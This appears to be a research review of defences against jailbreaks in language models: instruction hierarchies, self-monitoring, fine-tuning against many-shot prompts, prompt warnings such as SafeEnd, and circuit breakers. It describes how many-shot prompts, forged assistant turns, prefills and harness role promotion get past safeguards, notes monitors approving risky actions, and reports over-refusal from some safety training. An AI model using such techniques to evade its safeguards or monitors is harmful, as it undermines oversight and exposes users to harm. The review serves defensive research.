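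Kariyappa and Suh also read the models' reasoning to find out where they went wrong. A model might overlook a relevant instruction, notice it but resolve the conflict wrongly, or reach the right decision and then fail to act on it. The usual cause varied with the model and the task. On the formatting tests, Qwen mostly resolved conflicts wrongly in short conversations and increasingly overlooked the system rule in long ones. In the safety tests, Claude mainly failed to act on correct decisions. In one safety example, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in a summary of its instructions.

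The argument about precedent predicts this last kind of failure, though the tests contained no harmful precedents. The experiments with self-monitoring are also consistent with that argument. In one set-up, a second copy of the model checks the latest message for conflicts while the first copy answers. If the second copy finds a conflict, the system discards the answer and restarts with a warning. In the other, the model drafts an answer, reviews it against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrites it if necessary. Reviewing the draft cut violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude and GPT-5.3.

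Kariyappa and Suh then let another model revise its attacks up to eight times. Against these adaptive attacks, the check on incoming messages cut the success rate by 56% for Gemma, 45% for GPT-5.3, and less for Claude. The monitor had detected the conflict in almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so many of the remaining failures happened after the warning.

The first check examines only the latest user or tool message, so with a forged offer like the one in the pharmacy example, it would have to recognise what "yes" refers to. The second check reviews the draft answer, and a reply containing the forbidden dose breaks the system rule no matter what came before it.

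### Removing or weakening the conflicting text

Other methods change the input or the model's processing. Yang and colleagues use a solver, a program that finds the best solution under fixed constraints. Their system splits the conversation into separate instructions and uses a language model to find pairs that conflict. Each instruction $i$ gets a variable $z_i$, equal to 1 if the system keeps it and 0 if not. The solver then maximises

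$$\sum_i B^{K - A_i} z_i$$

where $A_i$ is the instruction's level (0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for the rest), $K$ is the depth of the hierarchy and $B$ is a large number. The solver may not keep both members of a conflicting pair. Because $B$ is large, one system instruction outweighs any number of lower ones.

The system then writes a new prompt containing only the instructions it kept and notices about those it rejected. Applied strictly, this would remove a forged example, because the example is not an instruction, but it would also remove the genuine earlier reply that a request such as "make it shorter" depends on. On the multi-turn test, the solver modestly raised scores under conflict, from 26.6 to 32.6 for Qwen3-4B and from 20.3 to 22.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

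Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, instead weaken the conflicting text inside the model. A language model contains many attention heads, components that gather information from earlier tokens. Each head adds up a value vector $v_t$ from every position $t$, weighted by how much attention $\alpha_t$ it pays there. The method, called V-Steer, multiplies some of the value vectors by a factor $m_t$:

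$$o = \sum_t \alpha_t\, m_t\, v_t$$

At the default settings, $m_t$ is 3.5 for the system rule, 0.25 for the conflicting text and 1 elsewhere. V-Steer applies the change only in heads where the conflicting text contributes more than the system rule to the model's first predicted word. It edits the stored values once, before the reply begins, so it adds almost no time per word.

In a controlled test, the system and user messages gave conflicting instructions, such as to answer in different languages. Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system message less than 18% of the time without V-Steer and between 70% and 92% of the time with it. On the broader IHEval test, V-Steer combined with a prompt explaining the hierarchy matched or slightly beat a training-based method on three of four models.

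V-Steer reduces the influence of a stretch of text whether or not it contains an instruction, so a server could in principle use it to weaken precedents in earlier assistant turns. The controlled test does not cover this use, since it sets system messages against user messages. Weakening all earlier replies would also make ordinary follow-up questions harder to answer.

### What it costs

The table gives scores out of 100 for two defences. The scores under conflict come from different tests, so they show the change within each row but cannot be used to compare the two research groups.

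| Defence | Model | Under conflict | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct answers (Yang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 → 16.1 | Rule following: 81.6 → 27.4 |
| Training on pairs of good and bad answers (Yang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 → 38.7 | Rule following: 81.6 → 77.2 |
| The same (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | 26.6 → 36.6 | Rule following: 89.8 → 89.0 |
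| V-Steer on whole messages, default strength (Zeng and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 → 82.9 | MMLU: 66.1 → 57.6 |
| V-Steer on whole messages, weaker (Zeng and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 → 60.6 | MMLU: 66.1 → 64.2 |

Training Llama only on correct answers ruined its ordinary rule following, while training on pairs of answers lowered it by a few points. But training on pairs also reduced Llama's score for identifying the language of a text from 95.4 to 47.9 when all the instructions agreed. Qwen's resistance to hijacking fell from 13.1 to 9.8, so better obedience to formatting rules did not make that model safer.

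V-Steer's weaker setting seems better, since it keeps most of the gain and loses about two points on MMLU. The version in the table boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, which contains the task, so some loss was likely. With the more precise version, Llama's scores fell by two points on average when the instructions did not conflict, but by 8.6 and 7.5 points on the two safety tasks.

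Self-monitoring does not change the model's weights, but it slows responses. In Kariyappa and Suh's tests on Gemma, checking incoming messages raised the median response time by 17%, and reviewing drafts raised it by 48%. Gemma almost never issued a needless warning. On the safety examples, Claude's review wrongly reported a conflict in 20.8% of the harmless cases, although such a report does not always lead to a rewrite.

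### Finer rankings and wrong labels

If conversation history needs its own place in the ranking, developers could add more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a five-level hierarchy and treats violations of higher levels as more severe. In the many-tier study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can follow an order they did not learn in training. They tagged individual instructions with a privilege number, using up to 12 levels, and told the model which numbers take priority. Their 853 tasks involve coding and following instructions, and a model passes a task only if it satisfies every instruction that takes priority.

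The best model on the benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7%. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two privilege levels. Human checks of the benchmark suggest that at least about 80% was attainable. On the coding tasks, changing the format of the privilege tags lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about eight points each. Accuracy also fell as the number of levels increased from 6 to 12, by up to 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number of conflicts rose too, from none to as many as 11, so the extra levels may not explain the whole drop.

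More reasoning helped. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks without reasoning and 60.9% at the highest reasoning setting tested. The tested models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results make it doubtful that a model without specific training would reliably follow a developer's "low priority" label on earlier assistant turns.

Even a model that follows the ranking perfectly depends on the software that assigns the labels. He and colleagues found that harnesses, the programs that run AI agents, can promote text to a higher rank. When one agent delegates a task to another, the harness may present the first agent's words to the second as a user message. Text that came from a web page, a file or the assistant itself then gains the user's authority.

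In tests on six coding harnesses, attacks achieved all 13 goals on every harness when the agents could act without restriction. Attacks also succeeded on the three harnesses that had an automatic reviewer to approve or block each action. In one case the reviewer classified an action as high-risk but approved it because the user appeared to have asked for it.

In another case, GPT-5.5 refused a harmful request it found in a file, but a second agent running the same model carried it out when the request arrived as a user message. The role label was probably not the only cause, because the first agent had inspected the program and recognised the danger, while the second started with a fresh context and ran it directly. Stricter hierarchy training would not fix this, because the second agent was already following the hierarchy according to the role labels it could see.

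## Does training on many-shot prompts stop a model from copying the pattern?

Many-shot prompts work by giving a model examples to copy, and an instruction hierarchy does not rank examples. The obvious remedy is to train the model on such prompts, each ending with a refusal. Testing this remedy means measuring how it changes the power law that Anthropic found in 2024 between the number of examples and the attack's effectiveness, since a model that withstands 30 examples may still give way after 300.

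### What the power law predicts

With $L(n)$ for the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer after $n$ examples, the law is

$$L(n) = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The measure $L(n)$ can show that an attack is gaining strength before any harm is visible. On questions about deception, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time after one example, 18% after 32 and 73% after 205. With few examples, the model gives almost no harmful answers, but $L(n)$ is already falling.

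An invented example shows what each parameter does. Suppose that $K$ is zero and that harmful answers become a real danger once $L(n)$ drops to 2. The number of examples the attacker needs is then

$$n^* = \left(\frac{C}{2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the attacker needs 16 examples. Doubling $C$ raises that to 64, while halving $\alpha$ instead raises it from 16 to 256. Halving $\alpha$ always squares the number of examples, whereas doubling $C$ multiplies it by a fixed factor, here four. If $\alpha$ fell to zero, extra examples would not help the attacker. A high floor would also work, because with $K = 3$, $L(n)$ could never fall to 2, however long the prompt.

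A defence that raises the intercept, $C$, but not the slope, $\alpha$, is also easier to undo, because an attacker can push the intercept back down. When Anthropic combined many-shot prompts with another published jailbreak, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length. In the invented example, a second jailbreak that halved $C$ would reduce the number of examples the attacker needs from 64 back to 16.

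### Anthropic's attempts to train the attack away

Anthropic first checked whether more of its ordinary safety training would help. It measured the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and during reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. The intercept might have risen because reinforcement learning can change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on its most likely words, which would alter $L(n)$ even if the model treated harmful requests the same way. Correcting for this lowered the intercept only slightly.

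The model was then trained on the attack itself. The supervised version used prompts with one to ten examples. The example questions and answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, but the final answer was always a good one. Training ran to about 1.07 billion tokens, and the tests used up to 30 examples. After training, the model was much less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt held no examples, but each added harmful example helped the attacker about as much as before.

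By contrast, once the same models had been trained enough, adding more examples of good behaviour no longer made a good answer more likely, presumably because the models already gave one by default. So the training had taught them to give good answers but not to disregard bad examples.

Anthropic also tested reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through that stage, replacing the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples. A second model scored the replies and penalised harmful ones. The intercept rose again but the slope did not change, even when many-shot prompts made up half of the training mix. The floor $K$ did not change significantly in any of these experiments.

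In its public summary, Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". The research paper suggests, though, that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts, and that a different kind of fine-tuning might still change the slope. Limiting prompt length would stop the attack outright, but Anthropic did not want to deprive users of long inputs.

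### A small model that stopped copying

A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reported that fine-tuning could flatten the slope. Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's study. The two researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that showed an assistant answering 8 to 49 harmful questions or insulting the user 8 to 65 times, then ended with a proper reply.

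Half of these prompts used the model's real role markers. The other half put the whole fake conversation inside a user message with made-up role labels, as an attacker would have to if the server stripped real markers from user text. The researchers added ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles so the model would keep its ability to chat and learn from examples.

They tested the model on four sets of prompts with up to 48 examples, or 28 for one set. Two sets came from sources not used in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was appropriate. The table gives the share of inappropriate answers at the maximum length, with a range where the judges differed.

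| Test set | No defence | Markers stripped | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Harmful questions, new source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, another new source | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

Fine-tuning worked on all four sets. Stripping markers was enough for the harmful questions, which is surprising because changed labels did not weaken the attack in Anthropic's tests. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their 8-billion-parameter model is too weak to recognise unfamiliar labels as a dialogue. If they are right, stripping markers would protect larger models less. Even on this small model, stripping markers failed against insults, which the undefended model produced 42% of the time after only four examples.

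Fine-tuning also flattened the slope on every set. On three of them it became flat or slightly positive, so further examples no longer made the bad answer more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery call fine-tuning combined with stripped markers the most effective treatment. The combination gave the highest $L$ at full length on three sets and tied with fine-tuning alone on the other, but its advantage in slope is less clear. For harmful questions from the training source, the slope was −0.013 with both treatments and −0.011 with fine-tuning alone, a difference within the margin of error.

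The pair abandoned two other ideas. One was to train the model to predict the fake assistant's bad replies as well as the good final answer, so that it would learn to tell the fake speaker from itself. This flattened the slopes very well, but they judged it too dangerous because the model might learn the bad behaviour. The other was to add vectors to the model's activations to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant, but this never reliably beat fine-tuning alone.

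The side effects look modest. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of them than the original, while still refusing truly harmful requests. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 7.85 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The fine-tuned model did less well on longer harmless conversations. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the two models' replies to real chatbot conversations side by side, it preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% of the time. The fine-tuned model gave shorter explanations and used fewer lists, so the judge may have been reacting to style. When replies were rated one at a time, 69% of the fine-tuned model's and 78% of the original's were rated appropriate. That difference was not statistically significant, but the test was too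 small to rule out a real drop in quality.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery think their result depended on the made-up labels in their training data. They write that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because varied labels make it harder for a model to learn a shortcut such as "refuse when the markers look like this". But Anthropic's models failed to learn a flat slope even when the test prompts used the standard format, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

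The two studies also differ in how many examples their prompts contained. Anthropic trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, which shows whether the effect of training carries over to longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on up to 48, so their model had seen prompts of every length it was tested on. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because Anthropic's slope should then have been flat up to ten examples and started to fall only after that, and Anthropic reports no such bend.

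Too little training probably doesn't explain Anthropic's weaker result. Ackerman and Panickssery used 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens each, or at most about 33 million tokens in total, a small fraction of what Anthropic used. Model size is a more likely explanation. Anthropic found steeper slopes in its larger models, so a pattern that is easy to suppress in an 8-billion-parameter model may be much harder to suppress in a bigger one.

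Even the more optimistic study leaves the attack possible on one test set, the harmful questions from the training source. The fine-tuned model's slope was still negative there, and by extending the line, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks would begin again at roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they took the model's context window, the longest input it can process, to be 8,192 tokens. But Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, so an attacker could send a prompt four times as long as that estimate. The estimate is rough because it extends a straight line far beyond the data, but it gives no reason to consider the problem solved.

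The evidence doesn't settle the question, but it supports the narrower claim that fine-tuning can stop a small model from copying bad examples at the prompt lengths used in training. A decisive experiment would train a large model on prompts containing up to perhaps 50 examples with varied labels, then test it on prompts containing several hundred.

### Longer prompts and newer models

Two later studies tested longer prompts, but neither repeated the training experiments at those lengths. Both give reason to doubt that the attack works only because the model copies harmful examples.

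Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful questions, each preceded by up to 128,000 tokens of other text. The content of that text mattered little. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Meaningless placeholder text also worked. When they put 128, 512 or 2,048 examples into the same total length, success varied more with the length of the prompt than with the number of examples.

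The main tests opened with an instruction that gave the model a secret role, so these results do not show that long harmless text is enough by itself to produce harmful answers. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt neared its maximum length. Much of the effect probably came from the instruction, and the long text weakened the model's resistance to it, much as added exchanges weakened system rules in Kariyappa and Suh's tests.

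This matters for training because the usual training set consists of harmful examples followed by refusals. According to Kim and colleagues, Meta had already reported that fine-tuning improved Llama 3.1's defence against many-shot prompts. They compared the 8-billion-parameter model before and after Meta's instruction training. The trained version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. The comparison covers one model and does not isolate the many-shot part of Meta's training, but it suggests that a model can learn to resist harmful examples without learning to stay safe in long prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery's tests would not have caught this. Some put a harmful question after a long run of refusals, but none put one after a long run of harmless questions with ordinary answers.

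Newer data also fit the power law less closely. Kim and colleagues found that attack success often rose, fell and rose again as prompts grew longer. They counted harmful answers instead of measuring $L(n)$, so their results do not directly contradict the law, but a smooth curve fitted to short prompts may poorly predict results for long ones.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with up to 256 examples. With no defence, the rate of harmful answers peaked at 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, after 64 examples, and rose to 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Two larger models had much lower rates, which also rose as the prompts got longer, reaching 10.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 after 256 examples. Larger models were more vulnerable in Anthropic's study, so their developers have probably added protection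 since then, though the kind is unclear from these results.

The same study tested MTSA and MUSE, two methods that fine-tune models to stay safe in harmful multi-turn conversations. Neither specifically targets many-shot prompts, but on Llama, MTSA cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE cut it to 25.0%. MUSE also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 9% to 28%. Training for safety over long conversations can therefore greatly increase over-refusal, although Ackerman and Panickssery found no increase.

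### Warnings and refusals added to the prompt

A provider can also add text to each prompt without changing the model. Anthropic tested two such defences on Claude 2.0, against attacks with up to 205 harmful examples. One put a paragraph before the user's prompt, warning that the question might be a trick, and a one-line reminder after it. At 205 examples, this cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The other put 20 harmful questions and Claude's refusals at the start of the prompt, which only cut the rate to 54%. A provider could add more refusals as the attacks got longer, but Anthropic considered it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack.

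The 61% covers only deception questions according to the paper's main text, but 256 questions from all four categories of harm according to an appendix. The appendix is probably right, because in a separate table the success rate at 205 examples is 73% for deception alone but averages 59% over the four categories.

Anthropic's summary describes the successful defence as "classification and modification of the prompt" before the model receives it, whereas the paper describes only the added warnings. A classifier that picked out suspicious prompts would spare ordinary users the warning, but it would also miss some attacks. The 2% figure doesn't account for those misses, because every prompt in that test carried the warning. Anthropic did not measure the warning's effect on harmless requests, leaving that to future work, and its summary says the company was still studying the effect on usefulness.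 A warning that the next question may be a trick could plausibly make a model refuse more often, so a provider would need to know that effect as well as the 2% figure.

Position may explain the contrast between warnings and refusals. Chen and colleagues placed a single harmful question and its refusal at different points in a many-shot prompt and measured how often Llama-3.1-8B still gave a harmful answer to the real question.

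| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench questions | AdvBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle of the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the real question | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The refusal hardly helped at the start of the prompt, which matches Anthropic's result with 20 refusals, but a single refusal after the question was enough. Anthropic put its warning in both places. The short reminder at the end may have produced most of the effect, but Anthropic did not test the two parts separately.

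This defence, which Chen and colleagues call SafeEnd, seems to have only small side effects. It added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-example prompt. Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest, and Qwen's rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on OKTest. No model's score on any general or long-context test fell by more than 0.7 points.

There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Chen and colleagues describe their main comparison as a test with 32 examples, but its attack success rates without a defence match those they give elsewhere for 64 examples on Llama and 256 on Qwen. SafeEnd also cut the success rate of two other kinds of multi-turn attack to 0.0% on all four models in the main comparison, including attacks that had succeeded more than 95% of the time. These results would be more convincing if an independent group repeated them. The main tests also include no attack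 designed to get around SafeEnd. The added example is fixed, so an attacker who knew about it could try to write a prompt that neutralises it.

The researchers explain SafeEnd by comparing a many-shot prompt to brief harmful fine-tuning. In Llama and Qwen, as the number of harmful examples rose from one to 16, the model's representation of the same harmful question moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. They argue that the refusal example pushes the representation back. This cannot be quite right, because these models process text from left to right, so words placed after a question cannot change the model's representation of it. The refusal can only affect later computation, as the model prepares its answer. Recent text may have more influence at that point, which would explain why position matters without the comparison to fine-tuning.

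Like other safeguards outside the weights, text added to the prompt protects only models that a provider hosts.

### The cost to learning from examples

The deeper worry about training against many-shot prompts is that a model might stop learning from harmless examples too.

Anthropic's evidence that harmless learning follows the same form of power law came from six tests of the base model behind Claude 2.0, including tests of trivia, logic and common sense.

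A simplified model from the same study shows why harmful and harmless examples might share a law. Suppose one component of a language model collects a vector $v_i$ from each example and averages them:

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

The rest of the model uses $h_n$ to decide how to answer. As $n$ grows, the average settles towards a fixed value $\bar{v}$. If $f$ is the probability that the model copies the behaviour in the examples, then on average

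$$\mathbb{E}[f(h_n)] \approx f(\bar{v}) + \frac{c}{n}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The gap between the current behaviour and the fully copied behaviour shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the examples are harmful. Anthropic did not test whether real models work this way, but if they do, a defence that reduced the slope for all examples would also slow the learning of harmless tasks. It would have to reduce the slope only for harmful ones.

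Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that this is possible, at least in a small model. They gave the model up to 64 examples of a puzzle in which it had to label each digit in a row of 16 ones and zeros as odd or even. The prompt did not explain the rule, so the model had to learn it from the examples. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original.

The parity puzzle is a fairly easy test, however, because the training data included number puzzles, partly to protect the ability it tests, and a row of digits looks nothing like a list of harmful questions. The training is more likely to make a model less useful where harmless examples resemble harmful ones. A content moderator might give a model 50 hateful messages with the correct labels, or a novelist might supply 50 lines of dialogue from an abusive character and ask for one more. A model that had learned to stop following examples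 whenever they became hateful or abusive would fail both users, and neither OR-Bench, which uses single requests, nor the parity puzzle would detect this.

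## How do circuit breakers interrupt a harmful answer, and have they held up?

A circuit breaker is a change to a model's weights that makes its internal processing break down once that processing represents harmful text, whatever led to it. Training on many-shot prompts, by contrast, teaches a model to answer well after a harmful context. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Several of them worked at Gray Swan AI, which offers a model built partly with this technique.

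Proponents of circuit breakers argue that it is easier to train a defence against harmful answers than against attacks. An attacker can word a request in endless ways, so a defence trained on known attacks tends to miss new ones, while the answers a developer wants to prevent form a better-defined set. The attacker also has to keep control through every step of a long answer. Refusal training mostly affects the opening words, which a prefill replaces, but a circuit breaker can act at any later token.

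### Representation rerouting

The main circuit-breaker technique is representation rerouting, which trains the model to change its representations of harmful text and keep those of harmless text the same. A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at a given layer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each list has 4,096 numbers.

The researchers began with two collections of text, a harmful set and a retain set. A language model without safety training wrote the harmful set, which contained short harmful requests and answers in many categories. The researchers deleted any example that closely resembled a request in HarmBench, the standard test of harmful requests that they planned to use later. The retain set held ordinary conversations, the harmless prompts from XSTest and, for Llama-3, examples of the model refusing harmful requests.

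They then made two copies of the model and froze one. In the other they trained only a small set of added weights, a common way of fine-tuning cheaply and with little disruption. At each training step both copies process the same text, and the training compares their representations at layers 10 and 20. For a token of harmful text, let $r$ be the frozen copy's representation and $r'$ the other copy's. The rerouting loss is

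$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r \cdot r'}{\|r\|\,\|r'\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training reduces the loss by turning $r'$ away from $r$ until they are at right angles. The loss is then zero and no longer turns $r'$.

For text from the retain set, the loss is the straight-line distance between the two representations:

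$$L_{\text{retain}} = \|r - r'\|_2$$

The balance between the losses shifts during training. With $t$ for the current step, $T$ for the total number of steps and $\alpha$ for a constant, the combined loss is

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

For Llama-3, $\alpha$ was 10, so the rerouting loss started with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with a weight of 0. Halfway through training, the weights were 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both were 5. Ignoring the retain loss at the start does little harm because the two copies begin identical, so the distance between them is zero. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one GPU. The trained model needs no extra computation when it runs.

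### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each representation had only two numbers, and the frozen copy represented a token in a harmful recipe as $r = (4, 3)$. The table shows the loss for four possible positions of $r'$.

| Trained copy's representation $r'$ | Cosine similarity with $r$ | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (−4, 3) | −0.28 | 0 |

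Training starts in the top row, and the loss doesn't push it past the third. Without the floor at zero, training would keep turning $r'$ until it reached (−4, −3), the opposite of $r$. That vector lies on the same line as $r$, so it would carry much of the same information with the sign reversed.

If a harmless token moved from (4, 3) to (−3, 4), the retain loss would be about 7.1, the distance between the two points. This penalty lets the same training move harmful text a long way while leaving harmless text nearly where it was.

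Cosine similarity ignores length, so (−30, 40) would score the same as (−3, 4). Zou and colleagues found that representations often grew much longer once a circuit breaker had acted, although the training didn't reward this. The loss also doesn't specify a new direction for the representation. In two dimensions, only two directions are at right angles to $r$, but in 4,096 dimensions there are enormously many, and the model's later layers probably can't interpret most of them. That would explain why the output becomes incoherent.

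The researchers also tried pushing harmful representations towards a random vector. On Llama-3, two versions of this failed to train properly, and a third had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 9.7% across six attacks, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B, using a random vector with a large norm gave a lower ASR than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%), but it reduced the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1. The researchers chose the cosine loss as the best balance between safety and MT-Bench performance.

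### Harmful replies without their requests

Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so the researchers needed text that would get past the refusal and trigger the processing they wanted to disrupt. They removed the harmful request from examples in the data and kept the harmful reply. This matters particularly for prefills because, without the request, the model could learn to associate the disruption only with the harmful content itself.

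A refusal depends mainly on the request $x$, while a circuit breaker reacts to the reply so far, including any forced words $\hat{y}_{1:k}$. Forced harmful text weakens a refusal, but it should help trigger a circuit breaker, and more so the longer it is.

The researchers examined the models' internal representations while the models processed a forced opening to drug-making instructions. In Llama-3, the representations at layer 10 and above changed sharply while the model was still processing the forced words. In Mistral-7B, when the researchers disguised the drug's name, the change came only after the model began to write. They report that models under attack commonly start a harmful answer, then lapse into meaningless text before revealing any harmful details.

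Tests that removed one ingredient at a time suggest that this choice helped but was not essential. Llama-3's average ASR was 5.8% without the extra data and 2.5% with it. The researchers did not use this data for Mistral-7B, which had little refusal training to get past, and circuit breakers still protected it. Removing the refusals from Llama-3's retain set lowered its average ASR further, to 0.6%, but also lowered its MT-Bench score, so the researchers kept the refusals and accepted slightly weaker protection in return for a more capable model.

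Developers using circuit breakers have to anticipate harmful subjects, though not specific attacks, because the method depends heavily on which harmful content the training covers. Models trained on a single category of harm resisted requests in that category well. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

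### What the user sees

When a circuit breaker acts, the user often sees a sentence that breaks down into repeated words and stray symbols, because rerouting does not train the model to refuse. Llama-3 may still refuse a plain harmful request in the ordinary way, since the training preserved its refusals. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) gave five harmful requests directly to the released Llama-3 model with circuit breakers. It politely declined four and answered the other, about self-harm, with broken text.

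Zou and colleagues suggest that a company could hide this from its users by monitoring the representations for signs that a circuit breaker has acted, then stopping the reply and explaining that the system considers the request harmful. They also mention redirecting harmful representations to a refusal, or to the marker that ends a reply, but leave both ideas to future work. Cygnet is Gray Swan AI's version of Llama-3 with circuit breakers and other controls. Its chat page ended the conversation when a breaker acted, but its API let the user continue.

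### The original results

The researchers attacked each model in ten ways, one of which was a plain request. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand. The table gives success rates for four of the attacks, the average of all ten, and the MT-Bench score. R2D2, the adversarially trained Mistral, had learned to resist an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the request.

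| | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Prefill | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised string | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Requests reworded by another model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
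| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The prefill row comes closest to measuring decoupling. On the original Llama-3, adding a prefill raised the attack success rate by 72.5 points over a plain request. With circuit breakers, it added 2.1 points on Llama-3 and nothing on Mistral. R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against the attack it was trained on, but prefills still succeeded against it on nearly half of the requests, and its conversational ability dropped much more than with circuit breakers.

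These prefills were generic, each agreeing to the request and restating it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that openings written for a particular request can work better, and Struppek and colleagues later found that the strongest strategy worked much better than a generic opening. Still, the generic prefills defeated the original Llama-3 in 84.9% of cases, so the fall to 3.3% is a real improvement, though it doesn't show how well the defence would work against a long, tailored opening.

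Forcing a model to begin its reply with a particular tool call has much the same effect as a prefill. When researchers did this with 100 harmful requests, the original Llama-3 complied 82% of the time. A prompt urging caution reduced this only to 78%. Circuit breakers reduced it to 14%, and the model's score on a test of ordinary tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

### Reading harmful representations instead of changing them

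If harmful text has a recognisable representation, a simpler defence might detect it and stop the answer. Zou and colleagues tested this by training small classifiers, or probes, on the same harmful and harmless data. The system checked each token as the model wrote it and replaced the answer with a refusal if a probe flagged one. They set the threshold so that the probes interrupted harmless conversations about as often as the circuit breakers did.

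Averaged over five tests, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 32.6% of the time with no added defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe, and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 80.6%, 19.0%, 14.3% and 11.2%. The neural-network probe did better than rerouting in two of the five Mistral tests. So part of the benefit comes from monitoring the whole answer, which any system that reads the model's activations can do.

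The comparison leaves out prefills, and the attackers in it did not know about the probes or try to fool them. It matters in practice because some providers now use probes in their production systems. Unlike a probe, rerouting also stays in the model when someone downloads it.

### A stronger attack on the same models

Zou and colleagues also claimed protection against attackers who can run the model themselves and alter the numbers that represent the input instead of choosing words. In the original tests, this attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests against Mistral-7B and 9.6% against Llama-3, both with circuit breakers.

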